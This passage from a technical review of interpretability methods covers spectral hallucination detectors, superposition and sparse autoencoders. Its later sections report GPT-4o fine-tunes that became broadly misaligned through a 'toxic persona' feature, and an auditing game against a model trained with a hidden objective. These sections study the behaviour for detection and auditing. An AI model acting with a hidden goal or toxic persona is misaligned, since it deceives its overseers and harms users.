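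Disagreement among a model's answers is a reasonable sign that it is guessing. But a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time, and its score will then be as low as for a correct answer. The method also needs several answers to each question, which multiplies the computation required.

### EigenTrack

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) follows the spectrum while the model writes a single answer, so it doesn't need extra answers. It joins the activations of several layers into one long vector per token, stacks the vectors of the most recent tokens, and computes the eigenvalues. It then calculates 22 statistics from them, such as the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, their entropy and their distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled examples to tell good answers from bad, processes these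 statistics in order as the answer grows.

The table gives their results on three sizes of Llama model, for detecting hallucinations and for detecting inputs from an unfamiliar field. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Method | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
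| Hallucination | EigenTrack | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
| Hallucination | INSIDE (EigenScore) | 0.753 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
| Hallucination | SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.809 |
| Unfamiliar input | EigenTrack | 0.855 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| Unfamiliar input | Cosine distance | 0.819 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| Unfamiliar input | Highest output probability | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.720 |

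EigenTrack scored highest in every column, but for unfamiliar inputs its lead over cosine distance shrank from 0.036 in the smallest model to 0.004 in the largest. EigenTrack's network trained on labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs, which cosine distance doesn't need, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the spectrum from the benefit of the labels. A fairer comparison would train the same network on simple measurements, such as the output probability at each token.

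For hallucinations, the comparison leaves out both output probability and answer length. Length matters because of how Ettori and colleagues built the dataset. They gave a model a passage with either its proper question or an unrelated question written by another model. They labelled the answers to the unrelated questions as hallucinations, with a third model as judge. The two kinds of question could easily lead to answers of different lengths or styles. A detector could also score well by detecting that the question doesn't fit the passage, without detecting anything false in the answer.

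The timing of the signal fits either explanation. Detection improved sharply within the first few tokens of an answer and then levelled off, which Ettori and colleagues take as evidence that signs of hallucination appear before the error does. A mismatch between question and passage would also be detectable from the start. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train the detector on this dataset and test it on another, where people have labelled answers to the same kind of question as true or false. *EigenTrack* reports results only on held-out examples from the datasets used for training.

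Its explanation in terms of noise is also doubtful. Ettori and colleagues propose that activations drift towards the Marchenko-Pastur law when a model hallucinates. The law assumes independent entries, but consecutive tokens in an answer share most of their context, and neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so even a correct answer breaks this assumption. The distance from the law may still help a trained classifier, even if it doesn't measure how noisy the activations are. With only three of the statistics as input, the network scored at most 0.789 on the 7B model, so much of the final score comes from combining many of them.

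Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 would give many false alarms if most answers were good. Suppose its scores for good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80% of the bad answers will then flag about 19% of the good ones. If one answer in twenty is bad, fewer than one in five flagged answers will be bad.

### Why a flag doesn't identify the fault

A user can't learn what was wrong with an answer from a flag based on eigenvalues, because eigenvalues contain no information about direction. Rotating every activation by a matrix R changes the covariance from Σ to RΣRᵀ but leaves its eigenvalues the same. An answer whose activations vary along directions for dates and places can therefore have the same spectrum as one whose activations vary along directions for computer code.

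Many harmless differences also change the spectrum. A list repeats the same format on every line, so its activations may spread over fewer directions than those of ordinary prose. A quotation in another language may add new directions, and a longer answer can occupy more directions because it has more tokens. Conversely, if a model puts a wrong year into an otherwise accurate sentence, the one changed token may hardly affect the eigenvalues.

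A flag shows only that the answer's activations had an unusual spread compared with the examples used to set the threshold, so the user still has to check the answer against a reliable source. An analyst who wants to know what was unusual has to examine the eigenvectors or another description that keeps the directions.

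## Splitting activations into sparse features

Eigenvectors keep the directions that eigenvalues discard, but they can still miss the features a network uses. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents three features by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Each feature is active on a third of the tokens, always with strength 1 and never together with another. The activations then average zero, and their covariance is:

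$$\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3} f_i f_i^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors, and the effective rank is 2. The covariance doesn't reveal a third feature, although a plot of the activations would show only three distinct points.

### More features than dimensions

This arrangement is an example of superposition. With three features in two dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular. A later layer can read the features back by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction. When only the first feature is active, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two wrong values are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative.

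If the first two features are active together, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it detects both at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and it detects nothing. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. If each feature is independently active on 5% of tokens, about 5% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on 50% of tokens, that share rises to 57%.

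In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress many artificial features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition. It first added less important features, placing them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The results show that superposition can happen in a trained network, but the paper says it is very unclear which of them carry over to real networks.

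A list of directions also can't describe every kind of feature well. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites a finding that GPT-2's learned position vectors form a helix. A dictionary of single directions could cover such a curve only in pieces, with different latents for different stretches.

### Sparsity that a network already has

Some activations are sparse before anyone trains a dictionary. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured this sparsity in MLPs in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. Most current models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their hidden activations are often close to zero but rarely exactly zero, and counting exact zeros would miss the sparsity.

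They instead keep the entries with the largest absolute values until these make up a chosen share of the sum of all absolute values, and set the rest to zero. For the vector (5, −3, 1, 0.6, 0.4), the sum is 10, so a share of 80% keeps the 5 and the −3 and sets the other three entries to zero. They apply this rule in every layer, lower the share step by step, and record what they call the critical sparsity, the largest fraction of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its performance.

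For the MLP's hidden activations just before its output matrix, critical sparsity rose from 50% in Gemma3-1B to 74% in Gemma3-27B. The trend was less regular in Qwen2.5, where the 3-billion-parameter model reached 71% and the 7-billion-parameter model 61%. Critical sparsity also varied between tasks, so a figure from one benchmark may not apply to another.

Even at 74% sparsity, a Gemma3-27B layer has about 5,600 active entries per token, far too many to read as a summary, and each entry may respond to several concepts. This sparsity also depends on the coordinates: rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has no zeros. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find new directions that need a much shorter list of active entries, called latents, to describe the activations. Because the SAE imposes this sparsity, a short list of active latents doesn't by itself show that the network's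 own representation is sparse.

### One token through a small dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the latents:

$$a=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the activation, a lists the strengths of the latents, and σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one latent, and the two b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

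$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j a_j$$

Take an imaginary dictionary with four latents in two dimensions: "country" (1, 0), "fruit" (−1, 0), "starts with C" (0, 1) and "past tense" (0, −1). The encoder uses the same directions with an offset of −0.2 for each latent, and the decoder offset is zero. The token "Canada" has the activation (3, 0.8), so the process is:

1. The dot products with the four directions are 3, −3, 0.8 and −0.8.
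2. Adding the offset gives 2.8, −3.2, 0.6 and −1.
3. A ReLU leaves "country" at 2.8 and "starts with C" at 0.6.
4. The decoder adds 2.8 × (1, 0) and 0.6 × (0, 1), which gives (2.8, 0.6).

The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Two latents are active, so this token contributes 2 to the average that defines L0. With λ at 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 3.4 = 1.36 and the total loss is 1.44. Restoring both latents to full strength would remove the error but raise the penalty, and so the total loss, to 1.52. This type of penalty therefore makes active latents weaker than they should be, as well as switching others off.

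### Other ways to make the latents sparse

Later designs change the rule that decides which latents stay active:

| Variant | Latents that stay active | What controls L0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All with a positive value | The penalty λ |
| TopK | The k largest on each token | k, exactly |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch of tokens | k, on average |
| JumpReLU | All above a threshold, at full strength | A sparsity penalty |

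Without the encoder offset, TopK with k = 1 would keep only "country" for "Canada" and reconstruct (3, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. BatchTopK could keep both latents by dropping a weaker latent on another token. This lets complicated tokens have more active latents than simple ones, but it makes the result for one token depend on the others in the batch. After training, developers therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold, which makes the SAE a JumpReLU SAE. With a threshold of 0.7, both "Canada" latents would stay active at their full strengths of 3 and 0.8.

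A Matryoshka SAE can use any of these rules. Its training loss is the sum of the losses for several nested dictionaries, for example the first 1,000 latents, the first 10,000 and the whole set. The first latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages them to represent common, general concepts.

### Choosing a layer, a text and a width

The information available at each token depends on the layer. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 spells words. After layer 17, changing latents on the word itself had little effect, because attention had already moved information about its first letter to the position where the model answers. To find out what the model uses at a token, an analyst should therefore choose a layer where changing the activation there still affects the output.

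The analyst also has to choose whether to split the residual stream or the output of one module. The residual stream includes contributions from all earlier layers, so it suits a general list of the features present. The output of one module shows what that module adds.

The training text should resemble the text the analyst wants to summarise, because an SAE can't learn a latent for something absent from its training data. A feature that appears on one token in a million will occur about 500 times in 500 million tokens, and ignoring it barely increases the reconstruction error. Neighbouring activations from one document are similar, so developers usually shuffle activations from many documents before training.

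Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with 32 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, or 73,728 for the same Gemma model. Training each one on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on a single A100 processor. A wider dictionary has room for rarer and more specific features, but it takes more compute to train and is more likely to split general concepts across several latents. A narrower one is more likely to merge features that need separate latents.

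### How many latents should be active

Researchers often treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off, since raising L0 improves the reconstruction but gives a longer list of active latents to read. They compare designs by plotting error against L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that each set of activations has a correct L0 and that other values damage the latents.

They tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The simplest test had five features, with two active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started from a correct dictionary and continued training with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features absorbed part of the first feature's direction. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents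 absorbed a negative component of its direction. By the same process, a latent for French poetry in a language model could include a negative component of the direction for Harry Potter.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, but at an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct. With L0 limited to 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had 4.88, so choosing the one with the lower error would have meant choosing the wrong dictionary.

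Starting training with too low an L0 is also worse than starting with one that is too high. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully learned them. A developer who is unsure of the right L0 should therefore start too high.

To find a suitable L0 when the true features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions:

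$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big|$$

Here h is the number of latents and d is a decoder direction. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more similar and the score rises. On the artificial activations, the score was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, small groups of latents detected labelled concepts best at the L0 selected by the score. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

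The result on Gemma is indirect support, because nobody knows how many features are truly active there. Correct latents can also have a high score, as the three directions in the opening example do, with a pairwise absolute cosine similarity of 0.5. The score therefore has no universal target, but it is useful for comparing SAEs of the same width on the same activations.

*A is for Absorption* gives a rough practical range for L0, based on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. The latents that best detected a word's first letter came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in later layers. The best L0 varied by letter, and other concepts may need a different one.

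### Dead latents

A latent that never activates contributes nothing to the reconstruction or to a summary. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts a latent as dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens. The number of dead latents depends on the text sampled, since a latent for Chinese poetry could appear dead on computer code.

Researchers found many more dead latents in SAEs trained on attention outputs than in those trained on the residual stream, and linked this to the spectrum of the activations. Across several models, the effective rank of attention outputs was typically about 60% of their width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the strongest 39% of directions in the attention output recovered 99% of the prediction quality lost when that output was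 removed entirely. The same recovery for the residual stream required 97% of directions. Much of the reduction in the attention output's effective rank came from the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, which shrinks some directions far more than others.

Attention outputs can be less compressed than the residual stream. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 1,122 for attention outputs and 990 for the residual stream. An analyst should therefore measure a model's activations before assuming that its attention outputs are the most compressed.

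The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, with 32,768 latents in each SAE.

| Activations | Effective rank | Dead latents, L0 = 32 | Dead latents, L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 26% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 0.1% |
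| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs had lower effective rank and more dead latents in every layer. But effective rank can't fully explain the dead latents. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 had almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32 one SAE had 46% dead latents and the other had 0.3%. Raising L0 also revived many latents without changing the model's activations.

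In one plausible mechanism, latents point in random directions before training. If the activations vary in only some directions, the part of each latent's length that lies along the others is wasted. Latents that training has already turned towards the directions in which the activations vary then give larger values, and the rest may never be among the k largest. Wang and colleagues conclude that low rank is a key cause but say that the causal mechanism is unresolved.

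### Starting the latents where the data are

Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only where the latents start. They take the SVD of a sample of activations, keep the strongest directions (768 of 4,096 in most experiments), and project each latent's random starting direction onto the subspace those directions span. The encoder starts with the same directions as the decoder, and training can then move the latents anywhere, including outside that subspace.

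They compared this with an ordinary TopK SAE and with AuxK, an older method that adds a loss term to revive dead latents. All the SAEs had 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50.

| Method | Dead, layer 15 | Error, layer 15 | Dead, layer 7 | Error, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 25,836 | 0.329 |
| AuxK | 55 | 0.322 | 98 | 0.298 |
| Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 | 5,308 | 0.289 |

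In layer 15, reviving almost half the dictionary reduced the normalised squared reconstruction error by only about 5%, so the number of live latents is a poor measure of how much more an SAE explains. In layer 7, the new method had the lowest error despite leaving over 5,000 latents dead, and AuxK's extra live latents did not bring its error down to the same level.

With a million latents, the new starting point alone left more dead latents than AuxK. Wang and colleagues then added SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a latent only when the current data give it a gradient, whereas the usual optimiser keeps moving inactive latents because of momentum from earlier updates. Together, the two changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. Wang and colleagues expect only marginal gains for activations that already spread over most dimensions, so the method is mainly worth trying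 on attention outputs and unusually narrow datasets.

### When one concept becomes several latents

A concept that has one latent in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into one for algebra and one for geometry. In an SAE for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L".

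To detect splitting, they trained classifiers on the activations of one latent, then two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an added latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that are flagged. Adding a second latent clearly improved the score for the letter L but made little difference for N. Splits were more common at low L0.

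Split latents are still readable, and the distinction between uppercase and lowercase may be useful. But the number of active latents isn't the number of concepts when concepts are split. A user who stops at the first matching latent may also miss half the relevant tokens.

### When a general latent stays inactive

Absorption is harder to notice. In a layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 appeared to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. Latent 1085 activated on variants of "short" instead.

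Chanin and colleagues showed that latent 1085 carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Disabling it greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had little effect once they had removed the part of its direction that meant "starts with S".

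Training produces this arrangement because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "short" always occurs with "starts with S", and the two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct them perfectly with a total strength of 2. If the general "starts with S" latent stays off, a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions also reconstructs them perfectly, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This reduces both the total strength and the number of active latents.

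To measure absorption, they looked for tokens on which all the first-letter latents were inactive but a simple classifier trained on the full activation still identified the letter. They counted a case only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed partly in the letter's direction. This method probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakened. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0.

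The examples where a latent is most active won't reveal absorption, because they don't include the cases where it should activate but doesn't. A user who relies on a latent to detect something should collect examples that ought to activate it and check how many do.

### When one latent mixes several features

Hedging happens when a dictionary is too narrow to give every feature its own latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) begins with two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent. The second feature occurred only when the first did, and in a fifth of those cases. Ideally the latent would represent only the first feature.

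Suppose the latent tilts by an angle θ from the first feature towards the second, and that both features have strength 1. If q is the share of the first feature's occurrences that include the second, the average squared error on those occurrences is:

$$E(\theta)=(1-q)\sin^2\theta+q\,(1-\sin2\theta)$$

The best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2q/(1 − q), so it is positive if the two features ever occur together. When q is 0.2, the best angle is about 13 degrees, and the error falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The latent then contains 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first. In the trained SAE, this ratio was about a quarter.

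A larger sparsity penalty did not prevent this, because mixing in the second feature never made the latent activate more often. A larger penalty did help when the second feature could also occur alone and the correlation was weak. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a larger penalty made no difference.

One test for hedging in language models added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should move along the new ones. The test subtracted the movement along random directions and used a copy that continued training without the new latents as a control. Hedging was much worse in narrow dictionaries, particularly those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536.

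L0 had only a small effect in this test, which seems to conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*. But adding latents doesn't allow more of them to be active at once, so the test may not detect mixtures that come from a low L0.

Absorption and hedging also affect the SAE's weights differently. In absorption, the general latent keeps the right decoder direction, but its encoder changes so that the latent stays off in certain cases. A hedged latent has the extra feature in both its encoder and its decoder. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have narrow inner dictionaries, so they reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing the weight of each nested dictionary in the loss, but both problems remained.

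### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference between the original activation and its reconstruction contains everything that no latent describes. Researchers usually report its size through the explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert x-\mathbb E[x]\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always giving the average activation. The value can be high even when a feature is missing. A feature with strength 1 on one token in 100,000 adds only 0.00001 to the variance, even if it matters a lot on that token. A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the latents are meaningful. In one artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, three types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

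Developers also replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. An SAE can look much better by this measure than by its reconstruction error. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the best SAE in the comparison above left a normalised error of 0.317, but inserting its reconstruction raised the loss by only 0.008. A small average rise can also hide a large rise on a few unusual texts, so the test should include the kind of text the analyst cares about.

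To test one latent, an analyst should add the reconstruction error back after changing that latent, as Chanin and colleagues did in their spelling experiments. Otherwise, the edit and the missing part of the activation both change the output.

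## Summarising behaviour with sparse features

An SAE lists the active latents for each token, which is too much detail for summarising a month of conversations. To summarise behaviour, an analyst counts how often each latent is active across many texts and compares two collections, such as a model's answers before and after fine-tuning. The latents whose activity differs most suggest how the collections differ. A language model can also read both collections and describe the differences, so the latents are useful only if they reveal something the language model misses.

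### Counting active latents

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run both collections through a network and its SAE.
2. For each latent, count the texts in which it activates at least once.
3. Rank the latents by the difference between the two collections.
4. Label the top latents by comparing texts that activate them with texts that don't.
5. Test each label on new texts.

If each model processes its own answers, the counts reflect both what the models wrote and how they represented it. If one fixed model processes both sets of answers, the counts describe only the text, and the SAE can come from a model that wrote neither set. In both cases it is safer to count the texts in which a latent activates than the tokens, because one long answer about cooking could activate a cooking latent hundreds of times.

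Suppose two models each answer 2,000 different prompts from the same source, and the SAE has 32,768 latents. The table shows four of these latents. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both models activated the latent at the same true rate.

| Latent | Old model | New model | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 120 | 240 | 6 points | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
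| List formatting | 1,900 | 1,990 | 4.5 points | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Cooking | 40 | 70 | 1.5 points | 0.004 |
| Medieval law | 0 | 9 | 0.45 points | 0.004 |

A p-value of 0.004 would be good evidence in a single planned test, but among 32,768 latents, up to about 130 would reach it by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0000015. Only the latents for apologies and list formatting pass. The medieval law latent would rank first by ratio because the old model never activated it. But a latent that is never active in one model's answers must be active in at least 21 of the other's to pass.

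Bonferroni's threshold guards against even one false finding. An analyst who can tolerate a few may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and keeps every latent up to the last rank k at which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Here q is the acceptable share of false findings. If 300 latents have p-values below 0.0004, chance would account for about 13 of them, or 4%.

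Such corrections do not remove systematic differences between the collections. The new model may write longer answers, which give every latent more chances to activate, so the analyst should compare answers of similar length. Fine-tuning on medical questions will also increase the activation of medical latents, whether the advice is good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by comparing a model trained on bad advice with one trained on harmless data from the same field.

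### Testing the label instead of the latent

A small p-value shows that a latent's activity differs between the collections, but the latent's label may still be wrong. To test the apology label, the analyst can collect 500 new answers from each model and have a judge who doesn't see the latents mark the ones that contain an apology. If the judge marks 30 of the old model's answers and 60 of the new model's, the p-value is about 0.001. An analyst who tests twenty labels on new data has to correct for only twenty tests. The threshold is then 0.0025, so the apology label passes.

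Once someone has marked the texts directly, the conclusion no longer depends on the latent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider this a major advantage, because a latent that misses half the apologies can still suggest the right hypothesis. But new data can't recover a hypothesis that was never listed, and absorption or a missing latent could cause such an omission.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends testing every hypothesis included in the search. Its dictionary comes from an SAE trained earlier on other text, so the list of hypotheses is complete before the analyst looks at the data. The analyst can then test each entry and correct for the size of the dictionary, but rare concepts will need a lot of text to pass.

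### Hypotheses from labelled text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use sparse features to find what in a text predicts an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. It then selects the latents that best predict the outcome and uses a language model to label them. The results describe the texts and their readers, not the network that produced the embeddings.

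One way to select the latents is LASSO, a regression with a penalty like the one that makes SAEs sparse:

$$\min_\beta\ \sum_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

Here y is the outcome for text i, z is the activation of latent j on that text, and the penalty λ sets most of the coefficients β to zero. If a concept has split into two latents that activate on nearly the same texts, a ranking by difference will list both, but LASSO will often keep only one.

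A latent can predict an outcome for an uninteresting reason. SAEs trained on speeches in the US Congress learned a latent for North Dakota, which could predict a speaker's party because of who represented that state. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets the researcher specify such background variables and selects latents that still help predict the outcome after controlling for them. Controlling for the speaker's state would remove most of the North Dakota latent's predictive value. A latent selected this way may still not cause the outcome. For example, headlines about protests might attract clicks because of the week they appeared.

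Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with alternatives that included prompting a language model, topic models, counts of short phrases, and selecting entries of the embedding without an SAE. On artificial datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs beat the other methods by at least 0.06 in F1. On real datasets, they report about twice as many statistically significant findings, with 10 to 100 times less computation than recent methods based on language models. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

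This is the best direct evidence that sparse features can find what a plain reader misses. It comes from the method's five inventors, who also wrote *Position*. Peng and colleagues also describe using the approach to analyse the human preference data that developers use to train chat models. In that data, people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

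### Persona features

In 2025 Betley and others found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on about 6,000 bad answers each, in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. All of these copies became broadly misaligned, but copies trained on good answers did not.

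They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from GPT-4o's original training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation was higher in the fine-tuned model. The average depends on both how often and how strongly a latent activates, so a latent active at strength 10 on 1% of tokens has the same average as one active at strength 1 on 10% of tokens.

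They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest rises and steered the original model with each latent's direction. After adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, they selected the ten latents that produced the most misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others were active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

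The rise in this latent also separated every misaligned model they analysed from every aligned one. They had ranked the latents using many of the same misaligned models, which makes this result less impressive. The search also relied on prompts already known to elicit the behaviour. When they repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor reading those 100 labels might notice these four, but would still need to know which behaviour to measure to choose between latents by steering.

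Someone could have reached part of the same explanation by reading the models' written reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models to give bad answers, this reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The SAE also gave the researchers a direction they could use to change the behaviour, and apparently an earlier warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the activation of the toxic persona latent rose substantially while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

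A fairer test of the early warning would compare the latent's average activation with a continuous measure of the outputs, such as the change in the probability the model assigns to a misaligned answer. The misalignment score counts only answers that cross a threshold, whereas the average activation can reflect any small shift. Diff Mining showed that output scores can reveal a change that never appears in the answers.

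*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the persona explanation by extracting persona directions before anyone has trained a misaligned model, so that it doesn't merely describe such a model after the fact. It also makes what it calls a mandatory comparison with random directions spanning the same number of dimensions. It cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space. This strengthens the persona explanation, but also suggests analysts may be able to find the direction without a large dictionary. Wang and colleagues report that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, which is useful to know but isn't a measured comparison.

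### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditors usually don't know what they are looking for. In 2025, Sam Marks and others imitated this with an auditing game, in which investigators tried to discover the hidden objective of a model trained for the purpose. SAE-based techniques seemed best at first, but Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning instead of exact words, was a good alternative.

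He took this mainly as evidence that training data is easier to understand than he had thought, and that methods based on a model's internals beat simpler ones less often than he had expected. But only someone who has the training data can search it. An outside auditor who has downloaded the model can train an SAE on other text and run the model on their own prompts, so the audit is still a reason to try sparse features when the training data is secret.

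### One dictionary for two models

Wang and colleagues used one SAE for both the original and the fine-tuned models, which could miss a concept that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2024, learns a shared dictionary from both models at once. For each input it computes one activation f for each latent, but each latent has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

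$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent is useful only in the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero length. Analysts measure this with the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

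A value of 1 means that only the chat model uses the latent, 0 means that only the base model does, and 0.5 means that the two directions have the same length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) applied this measure to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder gave 3,176 "chat-only" latents, with values above 0.9, but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

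The sparsity penalty causes the error. For each latent, the standard crosscoder pays

$$f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

multiplied by a constant λ. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, so the correct value of Δ is 0.85. With λ at 0.6, the penalty lowers both strengths by 0.3. The chat strength becomes 0.7, the base strength becomes zero, and Δ becomes 1. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but it ends up in the reconstruction error.

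A shared concept can also become two latents with the same direction, one for each model. If its strength is 1 in both models, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether the crosscoder uses one shared latent or two separate ones, so it does not favour the shared latent. In this case, called latent decoupling, one of the two latents looks chat-only even though the base model also has the concept.

To find such cases, they ask how much of a latent's chat direction would best rebuild each model's activations:

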